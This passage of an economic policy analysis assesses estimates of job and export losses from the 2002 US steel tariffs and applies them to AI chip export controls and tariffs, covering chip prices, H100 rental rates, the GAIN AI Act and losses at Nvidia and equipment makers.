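The 200,000 figure comes from economists Joseph Francois and Laura Baughman, who worked for the Consuming Industries Trade Action Coalition (CITAC), a lobby group for steel users. Using 36 months of national data, they regressed employment in steel-using industries on steel prices and total manufacturing employment. Their estimate covers jobs lost to higher steel prices from any cause. CITAC's *More American Workers Lost Their Jobs Last Year Due to Higher Steel Prices* (2003) attributes the price increase only "in large part" to the tariffs.

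Francois and Baughman's estimate that steel prices eliminated 200,000 jobs is best read as an upper limit. Thirty-six observations are very few for separating steel prices from everything else that affected factories during a recession and a slow recovery. Steel-using industries lost 370,600 jobs in 2002, according to the think tank NCPA, so the estimate attributes more than half of that decline to steel prices. Before the tariffs took effect, Francois and Baughman had forecast, in projections that CITAC published, losses of only 36,200 jobs with an average tariff of 9.2% and 74,500 with one of 20.7%.

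Gary Hufbauer and Ben Goodrich of the Peterson Institute for International Economics produced the 26,000 figure in a 2003 policy analysis. They were not working for a lobby group, which is a point in their favor. But Lake and Liu cite the total without describing how Hufbauer and Goodrich calculated it, so the figure is of little use beyond marking the low end of the range.

Lake and Liu's own draft contains a figure of about 110,000 for 2003. For each zone they multiply three numbers and then add up the results:

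jobs lost = Σ over zones of (2003 coefficient × exposure × working-age population)

This calculation uses a much better comparison than 36 months of national totals, but like Flaaen and Pierce's national figure, it assumes no job losses where there was no exposure. It also includes losses that had appeared by March 2001. Counting only the change in the coefficient after that date reduces the total to 110,000 × (22.08 − 11.64) ÷ 22.08, or about 52,000.

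The 110,000 figure is also hard to reconcile with the draft's 36%. The United States lost nearly 3 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2003, and 110,000 is only about 4% of that. If the gap in exposure between two fairly typical zones explains 36% of the average decline, the tariffs as a whole should explain far more than 4%. A loss in the tens of thousands seems most likely, but the evidence does not support a precise number.

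### Why customers did not come back

*The Long-Term Impact of Steel Tariffs on U.S. Manufacturing* (Cox, 2022) studies the foreign customers of American steel users. Its sample covers products that accounted for about a quarter of US exports in 2001. The tariffs ranged from 8% to 30% depending on the type of steel, so Cox needed to know which types each industry used. She identified these from 31,134 requests for exemption from the 2018 tariffs, in which companies had to specify the product they wanted to import. This method assumes that industries used much the same steel in 2002 as in 2018.

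Two products in her data show why this detail is useful. Steel makes up about 5% of costs for both central heating boilers and a type of industrial mold, but the tariff on the mold makers' steel was about twice as high. Between 2001 and 2003, US exports of the boilers fell by 1.3%, while exports of the molds fell by 12.5%.

Cox compares industries in the same way across the whole sample, running a separate regression for each year:

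change in export share since 2001 = α + β × (rise in the industry's steel tariff) + controls

Cox finds that a tariff increase 13.5 percentage points larger, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, lowered the US share of world exports by about 1 percentage point, or 2 points in steel-intensive industries. The share was still below its earlier level at least eight years after the tariffs ended. Because she measures changes from 2001, her results avoid the problem of losses that appear before the tariffs.

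Germany, Japan, France, Italy and Canada, the five largest rival exporters, together gained about as much market share as the United States lost. The next five gained no measurable share. American exporters also lost whole trading relationships, which Cox counts as combinations of a product, a US customs district and a destination country. The same 13.5-point difference led an industry to lose 8 to 15 of these relationships, compared with an average of 120 per product. The count falls only when exports within a combination stop entirely.

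Cox's estimates for the value of exports are less believable. They imply that by 2009, a steel-intensive industry facing a 20% steel tariff exported 80% less than it would have without one. She points out that the gap built up over eight years. But steel makes up about 24% of costs in such industries, so the tariff raised their costs by less than 5%, and only for two years.

To explain the persistence, Cox builds a model in which buyers pay a one-time cost to start buying from a foreign supplier, but nothing to start buying from a domestic one. In each period the buyer chooses the supplier with the lowest total cost:

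total cost = price today + κ (if the supplier is foreign and new) + 0.99 × expected future cost

The switching cost κ stands for expenses such as finding and testing a supplier. Cox sets it at 40% of one period's price, the value that best reproduces her export results.

Suppose a German manufacturer buys one American part a year for $100, while a German supplier charges $101. A 25% steel tariff raises the American price to $106. The manufacturer thinks the tariff is equally likely to be on or off in any future year, so it expects the American part to cost $103 on average. It switches to the German supplier at no cost. When the tariff ends, the American part is $1 cheaper again, but switching back costs $40. Even if the manufacturer were sure the tariff would never return, it would need 40 years to recover that cost, so it stays with the German supplier.

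Switching costs also make buyers reluctant to leave their suppliers. In Cox's simulation, a two-year tariff reduces exports by 10% at most, but they recover slowly. Without switching costs, exports fall by 35% and recover as soon as the tariff ends. If buyers believe each policy change is permanent, more of them leave when the tariff begins and more return when it ends.

The model also explains why American customers came back. Imports of goods made with steel rose while the tariffs were in force, then returned to their earlier level as soon as they ended. In the model, Americans who had turned to foreign suppliers could return to domestic ones without switching costs. But Cox assumed this difference between foreign and domestic suppliers, and she says it needs more empirical study. The model's good fit shows only that switching costs could have caused the pattern. Plant closures would also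 reduce exports for years, because customers could not go back to a closed plant.

Studies that stop when a tariff ends miss most of its cost. Cox adds exporters' lost profits to steel importers' losses, after allowing for tariff revenue. Her annual estimates are statistically significant from 2002 to 2006 and total about $49 billion over those years, with about four fifths of that coming after the tariffs ended. The amount is uncertain because it depends on her export estimates.

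### What this predicts for other policies

If Cox's explanation is right, the lasting harm from a policy depends on how many customers leave while it is in force and whether they find it worth the trouble to return. Customers are less likely to return if they expect the restriction to come back, so exporters could lose more customers if their government repeatedly imposes and removes a restriction than if it imposes it once and credibly promises not to do so again.

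Losses are also most likely to last when a rival's product is nearly as good. In the German example, the American part was only $1 cheaper. If it were $60 cheaper, the manufacturer would recover the $40 switching cost within a year and would probably return. Cox's model keeps each producer's efficiency fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival improves as its sales grow, which would make customers even less likely to return.

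An export ban could do more lasting damage than a tariff. Under a tariff, buyers who would find it expensive to switch suppliers can pay the higher price and stay. A ban forces even the most loyal customers to leave, and they face the same switching costs if they later want to return. The number of customers a seller loses for good then depends mainly on how well they manage without its product. For American chip firms, that means how well Chinese buyers do with Chinese chips.

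## What chip export controls do to prices for American AI users

A ban on exporting chips could make them cheaper for American buyers, at least for a while, whereas a tariff on chips would make them more expensive. How much buyers save under a ban, and for how long, depends on what the chip designer does with the chips it can no longer sell abroad.

### The same chip under a tariff and an export ban

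Suppose an American company designs a chip and can get only 100,000 of them made in Taiwan this year. Demand in each country, in thousands of chips, depends on the price P, in thousands of dollars:

American demand = 140 − 2P

Chinese demand = 50 − P

At $30,000, Americans buy 80,000 chips and Chinese customers buy 20,000, which uses up the supply.

Now suppose the United States puts a 25% tariff on imported chips. If the designer kept charging $30,000 before tax, Americans would pay $37,500 and buy only 65,000 chips, leaving 15,000 unsold. The designer therefore cuts its price to about $25,700 in both countries. With the tariff, Americans pay about $32,100, and about 4,300 chips they would have bought go to China instead.

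Under an export ban, the designer has to sell all 100,000 chips in America. Americans want that many only if the price falls to $20,000, a third less than before. The general rule is:

fall in price (%) = extra chips for American buyers (%) ÷ elasticity of American demand

Elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Here the ban gives Americans 25% more chips and the elasticity is 0.75, so the price falls by 33%. With an elasticity of 3, it would fall by only about 8%. The price would also fall less if the designer could sell some of the extra chips in Europe or the Gulf.

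A ban on sales to China may shorten Americans' wait for chips without lowering the price, because some sellers prefer to hold their price steady and let customers wait. At $25,000, Americans would want 90,000 chips and Chinese customers 25,000, but only 100,000 exist. A ban removes the Chinese orders, which leaves enough chips for every American who wants one at that price.

### If the designer makes fewer chips

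Supply will most likely be fixed for a few months, while the designer is committed to chips it has already ordered. After that it can order fewer. If it cuts production to 80,000, the American price returns to $30,000 and the ban has no effect on American buyers. If it cancels only half of the Chinese volume, the price settles at $25,000.

Some chips, such as Nvidia's H20, are also of little use to American customers who can buy faster ones. Americans benefit only if Nvidia uses the H20's foundry capacity and memory to make other chips, but TSMC may sell that capacity to a different company.

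### If research costs fall on fewer sales

The benefit could also turn into a cost later, because designing a chip is expensive however many the company sells:

average cost = fixed cost ÷ chips sold + cost of making one more chip

*Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive*, by the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives the example of a company with a fixed cost of $400,000 and a cost of $10,000 per chip. Its average cost is $14,000 per chip if it sells 100 chips and $15,333 if export controls limit it to 75. At a price of about $14,500, the company makes $50,000 selling 100 chips but loses $62,500 selling 75. ITIF argues that American firms would then have less to spend on research, while Chinese rivals would gain the sales they need to lower their own costs.

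A higher average cost does not by itself raise the price. The company has already spent the $400,000, so its most profitable price depends on demand and on the cost of making one more chip. Users pay more only if the company later cuts its research or leaves the market.

ITIF's hypothetical company is also close to breaking even, unlike Nvidia. ITIF cites a McKinsey estimate that a 5-nanometer chip costs about $540 million to design. Nvidia's data-center business took in $89 billion in the quarter ending in July 2026, according to company filings cited by IntuitionLabs, a software company. The design cost is 0.6% of that revenue. Nvidia spends far more on research than the cost of one chip design, but the comparison suggests that ITIF's example fits a small designer better than it fits Nvidia.

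However, even a modest slowdown in research would matter to users. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's data-center chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices have doubled about every five years. At those rates, the chip cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 29% a year. If lost sales slowed the doubling of computing power to every 1.6 years, the same computing would cost about 29% more after five years than it would have otherwise. That could cancel out an early saving as large as the one in the example above.

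### What happened when the United States banned oil exports

Crude oil is the closest case with measured effects. From 1975 to 2015, the United States banned most crude exports, with exceptions such as sales to Canada. The ban mattered little while American output was declining. But shale drilling raised production from 5.4 million barrels a day in 2009 to 9.4 million in 2015, and producers could not export most of the extra oil. At one point in 2011, the main American benchmark was about $31 a barrel cheaper than foreign crude, in 2019 dollars.

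GAO's *Crude Oil Markets* (2020), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examines what happened after Congress repealed the ban in December 2015. For each of the five largest oil-producing states, it measures the gap between the price local producers received and the price of Brent, the world benchmark:

gap = ln(state price) − ln(Brent price)

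Taking logarithms makes this roughly a percentage difference. GAO then uses a statistical procedure that treats every month as a possible turning point and keeps only the clearest jumps, so it does not build the date of the repeal into the method.

| State | Rise in local price relative to Brent | Month it began | Month of the next fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4.6% | February 2016 | June 2017 |
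| North Dakota | 8.4% | March 2016 | November 2018 |
| Oklahoma | 4.9% | May 2016 | August 2017 |
| Colorado | 4.1% | May 2016 | July 2017 |
| New Mexico | No significant change | | |

The ban had probably been giving American refiners a discount of about this size. But over the same years, new pipelines were raising local prices by making it cheaper to move oil to refineries and ports. Many refineries were also built for heavier oil than the shale fields produced, which would have lowered the price of shale oil even without a ban. GAO has no comparison group of producers unaffected by the ban, so it cannot fully separate these causes. When production later outgrew the pipelines, prices in some regions fell again.

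Repealing the crude oil export ban cost refiners money. GAO finds that the gap between New York gasoline and crude prices narrowed by 9% to 17% in 2016. U.S. crude rose by only 4% to 8% against Brent, so something besides the repeal must also have reduced refiners' margins.

Refiners could not pass the higher cost of crude on to drivers, because the world market largely sets the price of gasoline. For the same reason, they had probably kept most of the discount on crude while the ban lasted. GAO's *Changing Crude Oil Markets* (2014), a review of forecasts from before the repeal, concluded that free exports would raise American crude prices by $2 to $8 a barrel but lower consumer fuel prices.

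Cloud firms are in the same position as the refiners because they turn chips into computing power for customers in many countries. If chips became cheaper but the world price of computing did not change, cloud firms would pass little of the saving on to AI users.

The oil ban also shows that supply adjusts in the long run. American output rose from about 9.3 million barrels a day in December 2015, when the ban ended, to 12.8 million four years later. Eight of the nine economists and market analysts GAO interviewed said that higher prices and a wider market had encouraged investment. A long ban therefore holds back production, some of which would have gone to domestic buyers.

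Chip export controls should lower domestic prices by less than a comparable ban on oil exports. The oil export ban closed off almost every foreign market except Canada, while Nvidia can still sell the chips it cannot send to China to most of the world.

### Shortages and rental prices since 2025

The controls can lower American prices only if Chinese and American customers compete for something scarce. In July 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years, but by early 2026 chips were in short supply. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a rush for computing power in which cloud firms sold out of chips to rent on demand. It attributes the rush to soaring use of AI, especially Anthropic's coding tools and open models, and to AI companies spending newly raised money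 on computing.

An AI chip needs foundry capacity, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins the two, so a shortage of any one of them limits output. The evidence is clearest for memory. SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices rose sixfold in a year, and IntuitionLabs puts high-bandwidth memory at 30% to 40% of the cost of building an AI chip. Making a weaker chip for China can therefore use memory that would otherwise go into chips for American customers, even though those customers would never buy the weaker chip.

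Many AI developers rent chips by the hour, so rents show what computing costs them. The best-covered chip is Nvidia's H100, from 2022. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives rental prices from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares actual deals with advertised rates.

| Date | Measure of H100 rent | Dollars per hour | Source |
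|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Spot and contract index | 6.62 | IntuitionLabs |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | 1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| February 2026 | Spot and contract index | 2.83 | IntuitionLabs |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| September 2026 | Ornn hourly price | 3.28 | 정 |
| October 2026 | Transactions | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | Advertised rates | 3.53 | EconoTimes |

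Only rows with the same measure are comparable, because the two measures differed by 79 cents for the same chip in October 2026. The one-year contract price rose by 38% in five months, and Ornn's price rose by 22% in the month to early September. Chips usually get cheaper as they age, but companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips turned back to the H100.

Rents fell after BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, as the theory predicts, but the fall has other plausible causes. Chip supply was growing, and faster chips were making the H100 less valuable. Rents rose around the time the government loosened the controls in December 2025, which also fits the theory, but the loosening cannot explain the rise. Rents had been climbing since October 2025, and by February 2026 Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China under the new policy.

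No known study isolates the effect of the controls on American prices. Rental price indexes alone cannot show it, because AI demand was changing much faster than export policy. A convincing estimate would need a sudden rule change that affected some chips and not others, and reliable prices for both groups. Theory gives good reason to expect that the controls save American buyers a small amount during a shortage, but the size of the saving is unknown.

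Hourly rents are also a poor guide to what AI users pay, because newer chips do more in an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, about 3.5 times the H100's October transaction price. But SemiAnalysis estimates that chips of the B200's generation can produce 30 times as many tokens as the H100's generation did a year earlier. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models read and write. If that estimate holds for a user's task, each token costs about a ninth as much in rent. Part of the gain comes from better software, which has also made the H100 faster, so the B200's actual advantage over the H100 is smaller.

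### The dispute over priority for American buyers

In 2025 some members of Congress argued that foreign customers were taking chips that Americans needed. Their proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American customers the right to buy AI chips before the seller could get permission to export them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the effort, and the Senate included the measure in the defense bill it passed that October. The House bill had no equivalent, and Congress left the measure out of the final law.

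Wccftech's *NVIDIA & AMD Could Be ‘Forced’ To Sell Their GPUs* quotes the bill's central principle of restricting exports "so long as United States entities are waiting" for the same chips. According to the bill, demand far exceeded supply and American customers faced long delays. The bill's priority for American customers also applied to chips that would otherwise have gone to allied countries.

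Nvidia denied any such conflict. "Our sales to customers worldwide do not deprive U.S. customers of anything," it said in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025). It added that foreign sales expand the market for many American businesses. The White House also opposed the bill. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. The administration worried that the bill would hinder sales of American chips around the world.

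CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, makes the fullest case against the bill. Howell calls the bill protectionism because it would ration even older chips that pose no security threat. He argues that there was no shortage for it to solve, and that its paperwork would delay deliveries to both American and foreign customers.

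These objections partly conflict, because the right to buy first would have blocked many of Nvidia's foreign sales only if Americans wanted those chips. If no American was waiting for chips, most of the harm would have come from paperwork. Howell's evidence that there was no shortage consists of statements by Nvidia and Kratsios, and the rush of early 2026 soon made Kratsios's forecast out of date.

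The bill's supporters had a weak case too. A queue for chips does not show that they are going to China, because booming American demand could produce the same queue. Settling the question would require Nvidia's order records, to see which customers waited and where the chips went instead, and public evidence of that kind is lacking. No H200s had gone to China in early 2026, so that chip, at least, had not been diverted from American customers.

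Priority for American buyers might also have raised prices. In the earlier example, 115,000 orders compete for 100,000 chips at $25,000. If the designer fills the same fraction of every order, Americans get about 78,000 chips. A right to buy first would give them all 90,000 they want and leave 10,000 for China. But the designer could raise its price to $30,000, at which Americans want only 80,000. No American buyer would then be waiting, so the designer could sell the other 20,000 to China. Americans would get about 2,000 more chips than they would without priority, but pay $5,000 more for every chip they buy.

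Since January 2026, BIS has required exporters to certify that American supply is sufficient. This gives American buyers a weaker form of priority, which protects them only as far as BIS can check what exporters tell it.

### The actual tariff on chips

The United States also taxes some imported AI chips through a tariff that works like the ones on steel. The 25% tariff, imposed under Section 232, applies to advanced chips bound for customers abroad and dates from January 14, 2026, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. BIS had eased its licensing policy for the H200 a day earlier, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) infers that the tariff was a condition for allowing H200 sales to China.

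The tariff applies only to chips within certain ranges of performance and memory speed, in three customs categories of data-processing machines and parts. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exempt uses: data centers, repairs, research, startups, the public sector, consumer electronics and civil industry. The data-center exemption is worth the most by far. Hsiao (2026) calculates in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost free of the tariff in the first half of 2026. At 25%, the duty on those imports would have been about $36 billion if buyers had imported the same amount.

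The exemption applies only to data centers larger than 100 megawatts, so smaller operators have to qualify another way, such as by being a startup. The exemption may also be temporary. The Commerce Department was due to report on it by July 1, 2026, but had published nothing by late August. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* described reports of a wider tariff that might drop the exemption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that a broad chip tariff would spare companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

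In October the exemption was still under review. A separate set of tariffs, aimed at countries that the administration accuses of producing too much, could also have covered chips and servers. According to 안 (2026) in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, the notice published in November excludes chips, because Section 232 already covers them, and also excludes IT equipment. That removes one threat to data centers, but the government can still widen the Section 232 tariff.

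CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that without the exemption, a 25% tariff on chips and servers would add 15.6% to the cost of building a data center, or $1.56 billion for a $10 billion project. This implies that the taxed goods make up about 62% of the cost. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, calculates that the increase would put at risk 474,000 jobs and $900 billion of investment planned for 2027 to 2031, or $180 billion a year.

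The 15.6% figure is simple arithmetic and useful, though it assumes that American buyers would bear the whole tariff. The $180 billion is a much less reliable measure of what the country would lose. It counts investment at risk, which may not all be canceled, and CCIA has an interest in a large number. CCIA also treats the lost investment as lost American output, even though by its own figures most of the money would go on taxed imports made abroad.

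The share of a wider tariff that American users would pay depends on where else chipmakers could sell their chips. In the example at the start of this section, buyers paid only a third of the tax because supply was fixed and the only other market, China, was small. Nvidia has eager customers in many countries. If it could sell the same chips elsewhere without lowering its price, American buyers would pay nearly all of the tariff, as importers did with most goods in 2025.

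## What lost Chinese sales cost American chip firms

An export control costs a seller the profit on the sales it gives up, less any profit it makes by selling to someone else:

cost to the seller = profit on lost sales − profit on replacement sales + cost of complying

How much a company loses when it can't sell to China depends mostly on whether it can find other buyers. It loses almost nothing if it can sell a banned chip to an American customer at the same price, but with no other buyer it loses its whole margin and may have to write off chips it has already made. In the most detailed study so far, American suppliers generally failed to replace the Chinese customers they lost. Nvidia is better placed to replace lost sales because AI chips have been scarce since early 2026.

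### When BIS restricts a customer

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures how American companies fared after BIS restricted sales to one of their Chinese customers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the study and revised it in February 2025. It covers a list of military buyers, the Entity List, and the Unverified List, which names buyers whose use of American goods BIS could not check. The three lists contained 732 Chinese organizations, about a third of them universities and other institutions.

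A commercial database shows which American companies were selling to the listed Chinese organizations. A supplier counts as affected if it sold to one of them within a year of the listing. Most affected suppliers make electronics or industrial machinery. The database doesn't record which products were sold, so some of these suppliers may have been selling goods that needed no license. The financial data end in 2022, so the results mainly concern restrictions on named buyers such as Huawei. They apply less directly to the October 2022 rules, which cut off all of China from a class of chips.

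The event study covers 250 cases and 156 suppliers. Its benchmark for normal returns accounts for the performance of the whole market, small companies and cheaply priced shares. In the 20 days after the announcement, affected suppliers' shares did 2.5% worse than this benchmark, with most of the drop in the first few days. Results varied widely, and in more than a quarter of cases the supplier's shares did better than the benchmark.

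Crosignani and colleagues calculate that the average supplier lost $857 million of market value, which, at a 2.5% fall in share price, implies an average company worth about $34 billion. Multiplying by 156 suppliers gives their total of $130 billion. A few very large companies dominate that total. The average affected firm had $15 billion of assets, but the median had only $1.9 billion. If the largest companies' shares fell by less than 2.5%, the total is too high. It could also be too low, because it counts one loss per supplier, even though BIS listed customers of some suppliers on more than one occasion.

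To measure the later effects, the study compares each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also export to China. In simplified form:

y_it = β × Affected_i × After_it + firm effect + (industry × size × year) effect + ε_it

Here y_it is an outcome for firm i in year t, such as the logarithm of its revenue, and β is the average change in the three years after the listing relative to the comparison firms.

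| Outcome | Change after the listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Operating profit, relative to assets | Down by 25% of its average |
| Cash flow, relative to assets | Down by 20% of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Bank term loans | About −47% |

The standard errors imply that revenue fell by roughly 3% to 14% and employment by 1% to 12%. Banks also charged affected suppliers more interest and gave them less time to repay, though they did not significantly cut credit lines. The lending results come from only 71 affected firms.

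The way the regressions select cases could exaggerate the losses. When BIS listed a customer several times under different names, the regressions include the case only if the first listing hurt the supplier's share price most. This rule excludes 17 of 156 cases. Crosignani and colleagues report that including them gives similar but noisier results.

Suppliers lost more than the customers BIS had named. They ended relationships with other Chinese customers 50% to 75% more often, perhaps because they feared that those customers would resell to a listed company or end up on a list themselves. They also started about 40% fewer new relationships in China. (The paper puts this fall at 60% to 68%, but its coefficients, −0.47 and −0.52, imply 38% to 41%.)

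Affected suppliers' total number of customers fell by about 13%. They gained no significant number of American customers within three years, and friendly countries in Asia and Europe did not make up a larger share of their customers. On average, 9.4% of their customers were in China, so either they lost customers elsewhere too, or the 13% estimate is too high, which is possible given its wide margin of error.

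The Chinese buyers adjusted faster. They formed 49% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable firms did, and suppliers in allied countries gained revenue. Switching costs, which kept foreign buyers from returning to American steel users, could also make this backfilling hard to reverse.

The American restrictions on exports to Russia in 2014 also hurt American firms. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper by Basker and Kamal (2026), finds that affected firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, but they also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. These side effects matter more now because, according to the paper, the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

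### Why $130 billion is not an annual cost

Like any event-study estimate, the $130 billion covers expected profits in all future years, because that is how investors value shares:

market value = Σ over t of [profit in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t]

Suppose a supplier permanently loses $100 million of sales a year, on which it made $25 million of profit. If investors require a yearly return of 8%, its market value falls by $25 million ÷ 0.08 = $312.5 million. The lost sales, the lost profit and the fall in market value are three measures of the same loss, so adding any two counts it twice.

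At 8%, the same formula makes the $130 billion fall in value roughly equivalent to losing $10.4 billion of profit every year forever, or about $50 billion a year for three years. Share prices alone cannot show which of these investors expected. Investors may also have priced in the risk of further listings or Chinese retaliation, which would make the fall in value larger than the cost of the listings themselves.

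Lost revenue overstates the loss to the United States, because it includes money the company would have spent on materials, manufacturing and staff. For an American chip designer, much of that money would have gone to Taiwan and South Korea. The national loss is closer to the lost profit, plus whatever workers lose while they look for other jobs.

### ITIF's forecast of a complete break

The largest job estimates come from ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025. Its main scenario is a hypothetical in which American companies stop selling any chips to China, including the ordinary chips in cars and washing machines that the controls have mostly not restricted. In three milder scenarios, the companies lose 50%, 25% or 10% of their Chinese sales. The 10% scenario represents a policy that relies only on the Entity List.

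The model is a chain of multiplications. In 2024 the world bought $630.5 billion of chips, China accounted for 24% of that, and American firms supplied 50.7% of China's purchases:

lost revenue = $630.5 billion × 0.24 × 0.507 = $76.7 billion

ITIF assumes that research spending stays at 17.7% of revenue and that employment falls in proportion to sales. With 345,000 employees and $318 billion of revenue, the industry takes in about $920,000 per employee, so losing $76.7 billion would eliminate about 83,000 jobs. ITIF then multiplies that number by 5.7 to get what it calls "downstream" jobs.

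| Chinese sales lost | Revenue lost in first year | Research spending lost | Industry jobs lost | "Downstream" jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $76.7 billion | About $14 billion | Over 80,000 | Nearly 500,000 |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | About $7 billion | Over 40,000 | Over 200,000 |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | About $3 billion | About 20,000 | Over 100,000 |
| 10% | $7.7 billion | About $1 billion | Over 8,000 | Nearly 50,000 |

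The "downstream" jobs in ITIF's figure are those that the chip industry supports by buying services and paying wages, such as jobs at logistics providers and restaurants. They are not jobs at firms that use chips the way a parts maker uses steel, so the figure cannot be compared with the jobs that metal users lost to tariffs. ITIF also assumes that the people who lose these jobs do not find others.

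The revenue figure depends on the assumption that American firms find no other buyers for the chips they would have sold to China. That is reasonable for a chip made specially for a Chinese phone, but much less so for scarce AI processors or memory. ITIF also assumes that American firms supply the same share of every type of chip China buys, which it acknowledges is not true.

The job figures also assume that employment changes in proportion to revenue. ITIF made this assumption because it could not estimate the real relationship, but the assumption fits chip designers poorly. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, while its operating expenses, which include most research and salaries, rose by only 57%. Those expenses may also fall more slowly than revenue when sales are lost.

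The AI boom has also made ITIF's baseline out of date. ITIF projects that, without decoupling, the American chip industry would have annual revenue of $396 billion after five years. Nvidia alone took in about $362 billion in the year to October 2026, although that includes networking equipment and complete systems. The $77 billion loss equaled 24% of the American industry's 2024 revenue and would be a much smaller share today. But American firms' sales to China might have boomed as well, which would make the dollar loss larger.

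ITIF, a nonprofit whose donors include technology companies, argues for minimal chip controls. Most of the model's inputs, including the multiplier of 5.7, come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the companies that would lose the sales. That doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, and $77 billion is a fair estimate of what American firms had at stake in China in 2024. The figure of half a million "downstream" jobs is much less credible as a forecast.

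### Research spending kept rising

ITIF worries more that companies with less revenue will do less research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* tests this on the 30 companies in the main American index of chip shares. Andreas Schumacher, then a visiting fellow at the Washington think tank, classified companies as affected by the controls based on what managers told investors on earnings calls. He then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

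After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, research spending rose by about 30% at both affected and other companies. Patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68% at affected companies and 27% at the others. Schumacher found no managers on the calls who reported less innovation because of the controls.

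These results rule out a collapse in research, but they don't show that the controls were harmless. The companies most affected in 2022 sold AI chips or the machines to make them, and they also gained the most from the AI boom. CSIS also points to the boom and adds that government subsidies may have encouraged spending. The 2019 comparison shows no sign of harm, and it is more informative because the AI boom had not yet favored one group of companies over the other.

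The New York Fed study does not measure research, so both sets of results can be right. A profitable company that loses some Chinese sales can protect its research budget by cutting staff elsewhere or accepting lower profits.

Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, debated the policy in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*. The reply to him concedes that controls cost American companies sales and profits, but argues that their position relative to foreign rivals matters more. On this view, losing a sale to Huawei is less dangerous than letting foreign firms undercut the controls, which would help China reach the technological frontier and later displace American products abroad. This argument supports persuading allies to join the controls, but it does not reduce the cost to the American seller. The rise in revenue at non-American suppliers suggests that rivals did gain while the controls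 were mostly American.

### The forecast for equipment makers

Companies that make chip-making machines had more to fear from the 2022 rules than most chip designers did, because China was a larger market for them. Rhodium Group's *Summary of Tech Controls*, an appendix to the research firm's 2022 analysis, estimated the sales that Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Teradyne would lose:

lost sales = Chinese revenue × share of China's chipmaking capacity at 22 nanometers or below

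The four companies earned $16.2 billion a year in China, out of $53.2 billion worldwide. Chinese-owned plants at 22 nanometers or below, the more advanced end of production, made up 8.8% of China's capacity. Applying that share to the companies' revenue in China gave an estimated loss of $1.4 billion a year, or 2.7% of their worldwide revenue. Including foreign-owned plants in China raised the estimate to $5.2 billion, or 9.8%. A second method, based on the plants' planned spending, gave estimated losses for 2023 of $2.8 billion without foreign-owned plants and $4.7 billion with them.

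Sales did not move as these forecasts assumed. The industry association SEMI had expected equipment spending in China to fall from $24.3 billion in 2021 to $15.4 billion in 2023, but it later counted $36.6 billion in sales there in 2023 and nearly $50 billion in 2024. The later count is somewhat broader, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. Applied Materials' revenue from China, which Rhodium put at $7.5 billion, reached about $10 billion in fiscal 2024. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment heavily to make older types of chips that the rules still allowed, and they had good reason to buy before the rules tightened again.

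The companies might have sold even more without the controls, so the boom doesn't rule out a loss of $1.4 billion to $5.2 billion, but it shows that a loss of that size was small compared with the effects of other forces on Chinese demand. Rhodium Group had also said that equipment makers had order backlogs of more than a year, so they could send some machines to other customers. Stockpiling may have made some sales happen earlier, in which case part of the cost will appear only when Chinese orders fall.

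### Nvidia's Chinese sales

Nvidia's experience shows how large one company's losses can be and how quickly they can change. In April 2025 the U.S. government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay within the earlier limits. The next month Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20s and components it could no longer use. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter, before the rule arrived, but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

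The $4.5 billion charge explains about half of the fall in Nvidia's gross margin in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell from 75.5% to 71.3%, according to Nvidia, and the charge equaled 2.1% of that year's revenue.

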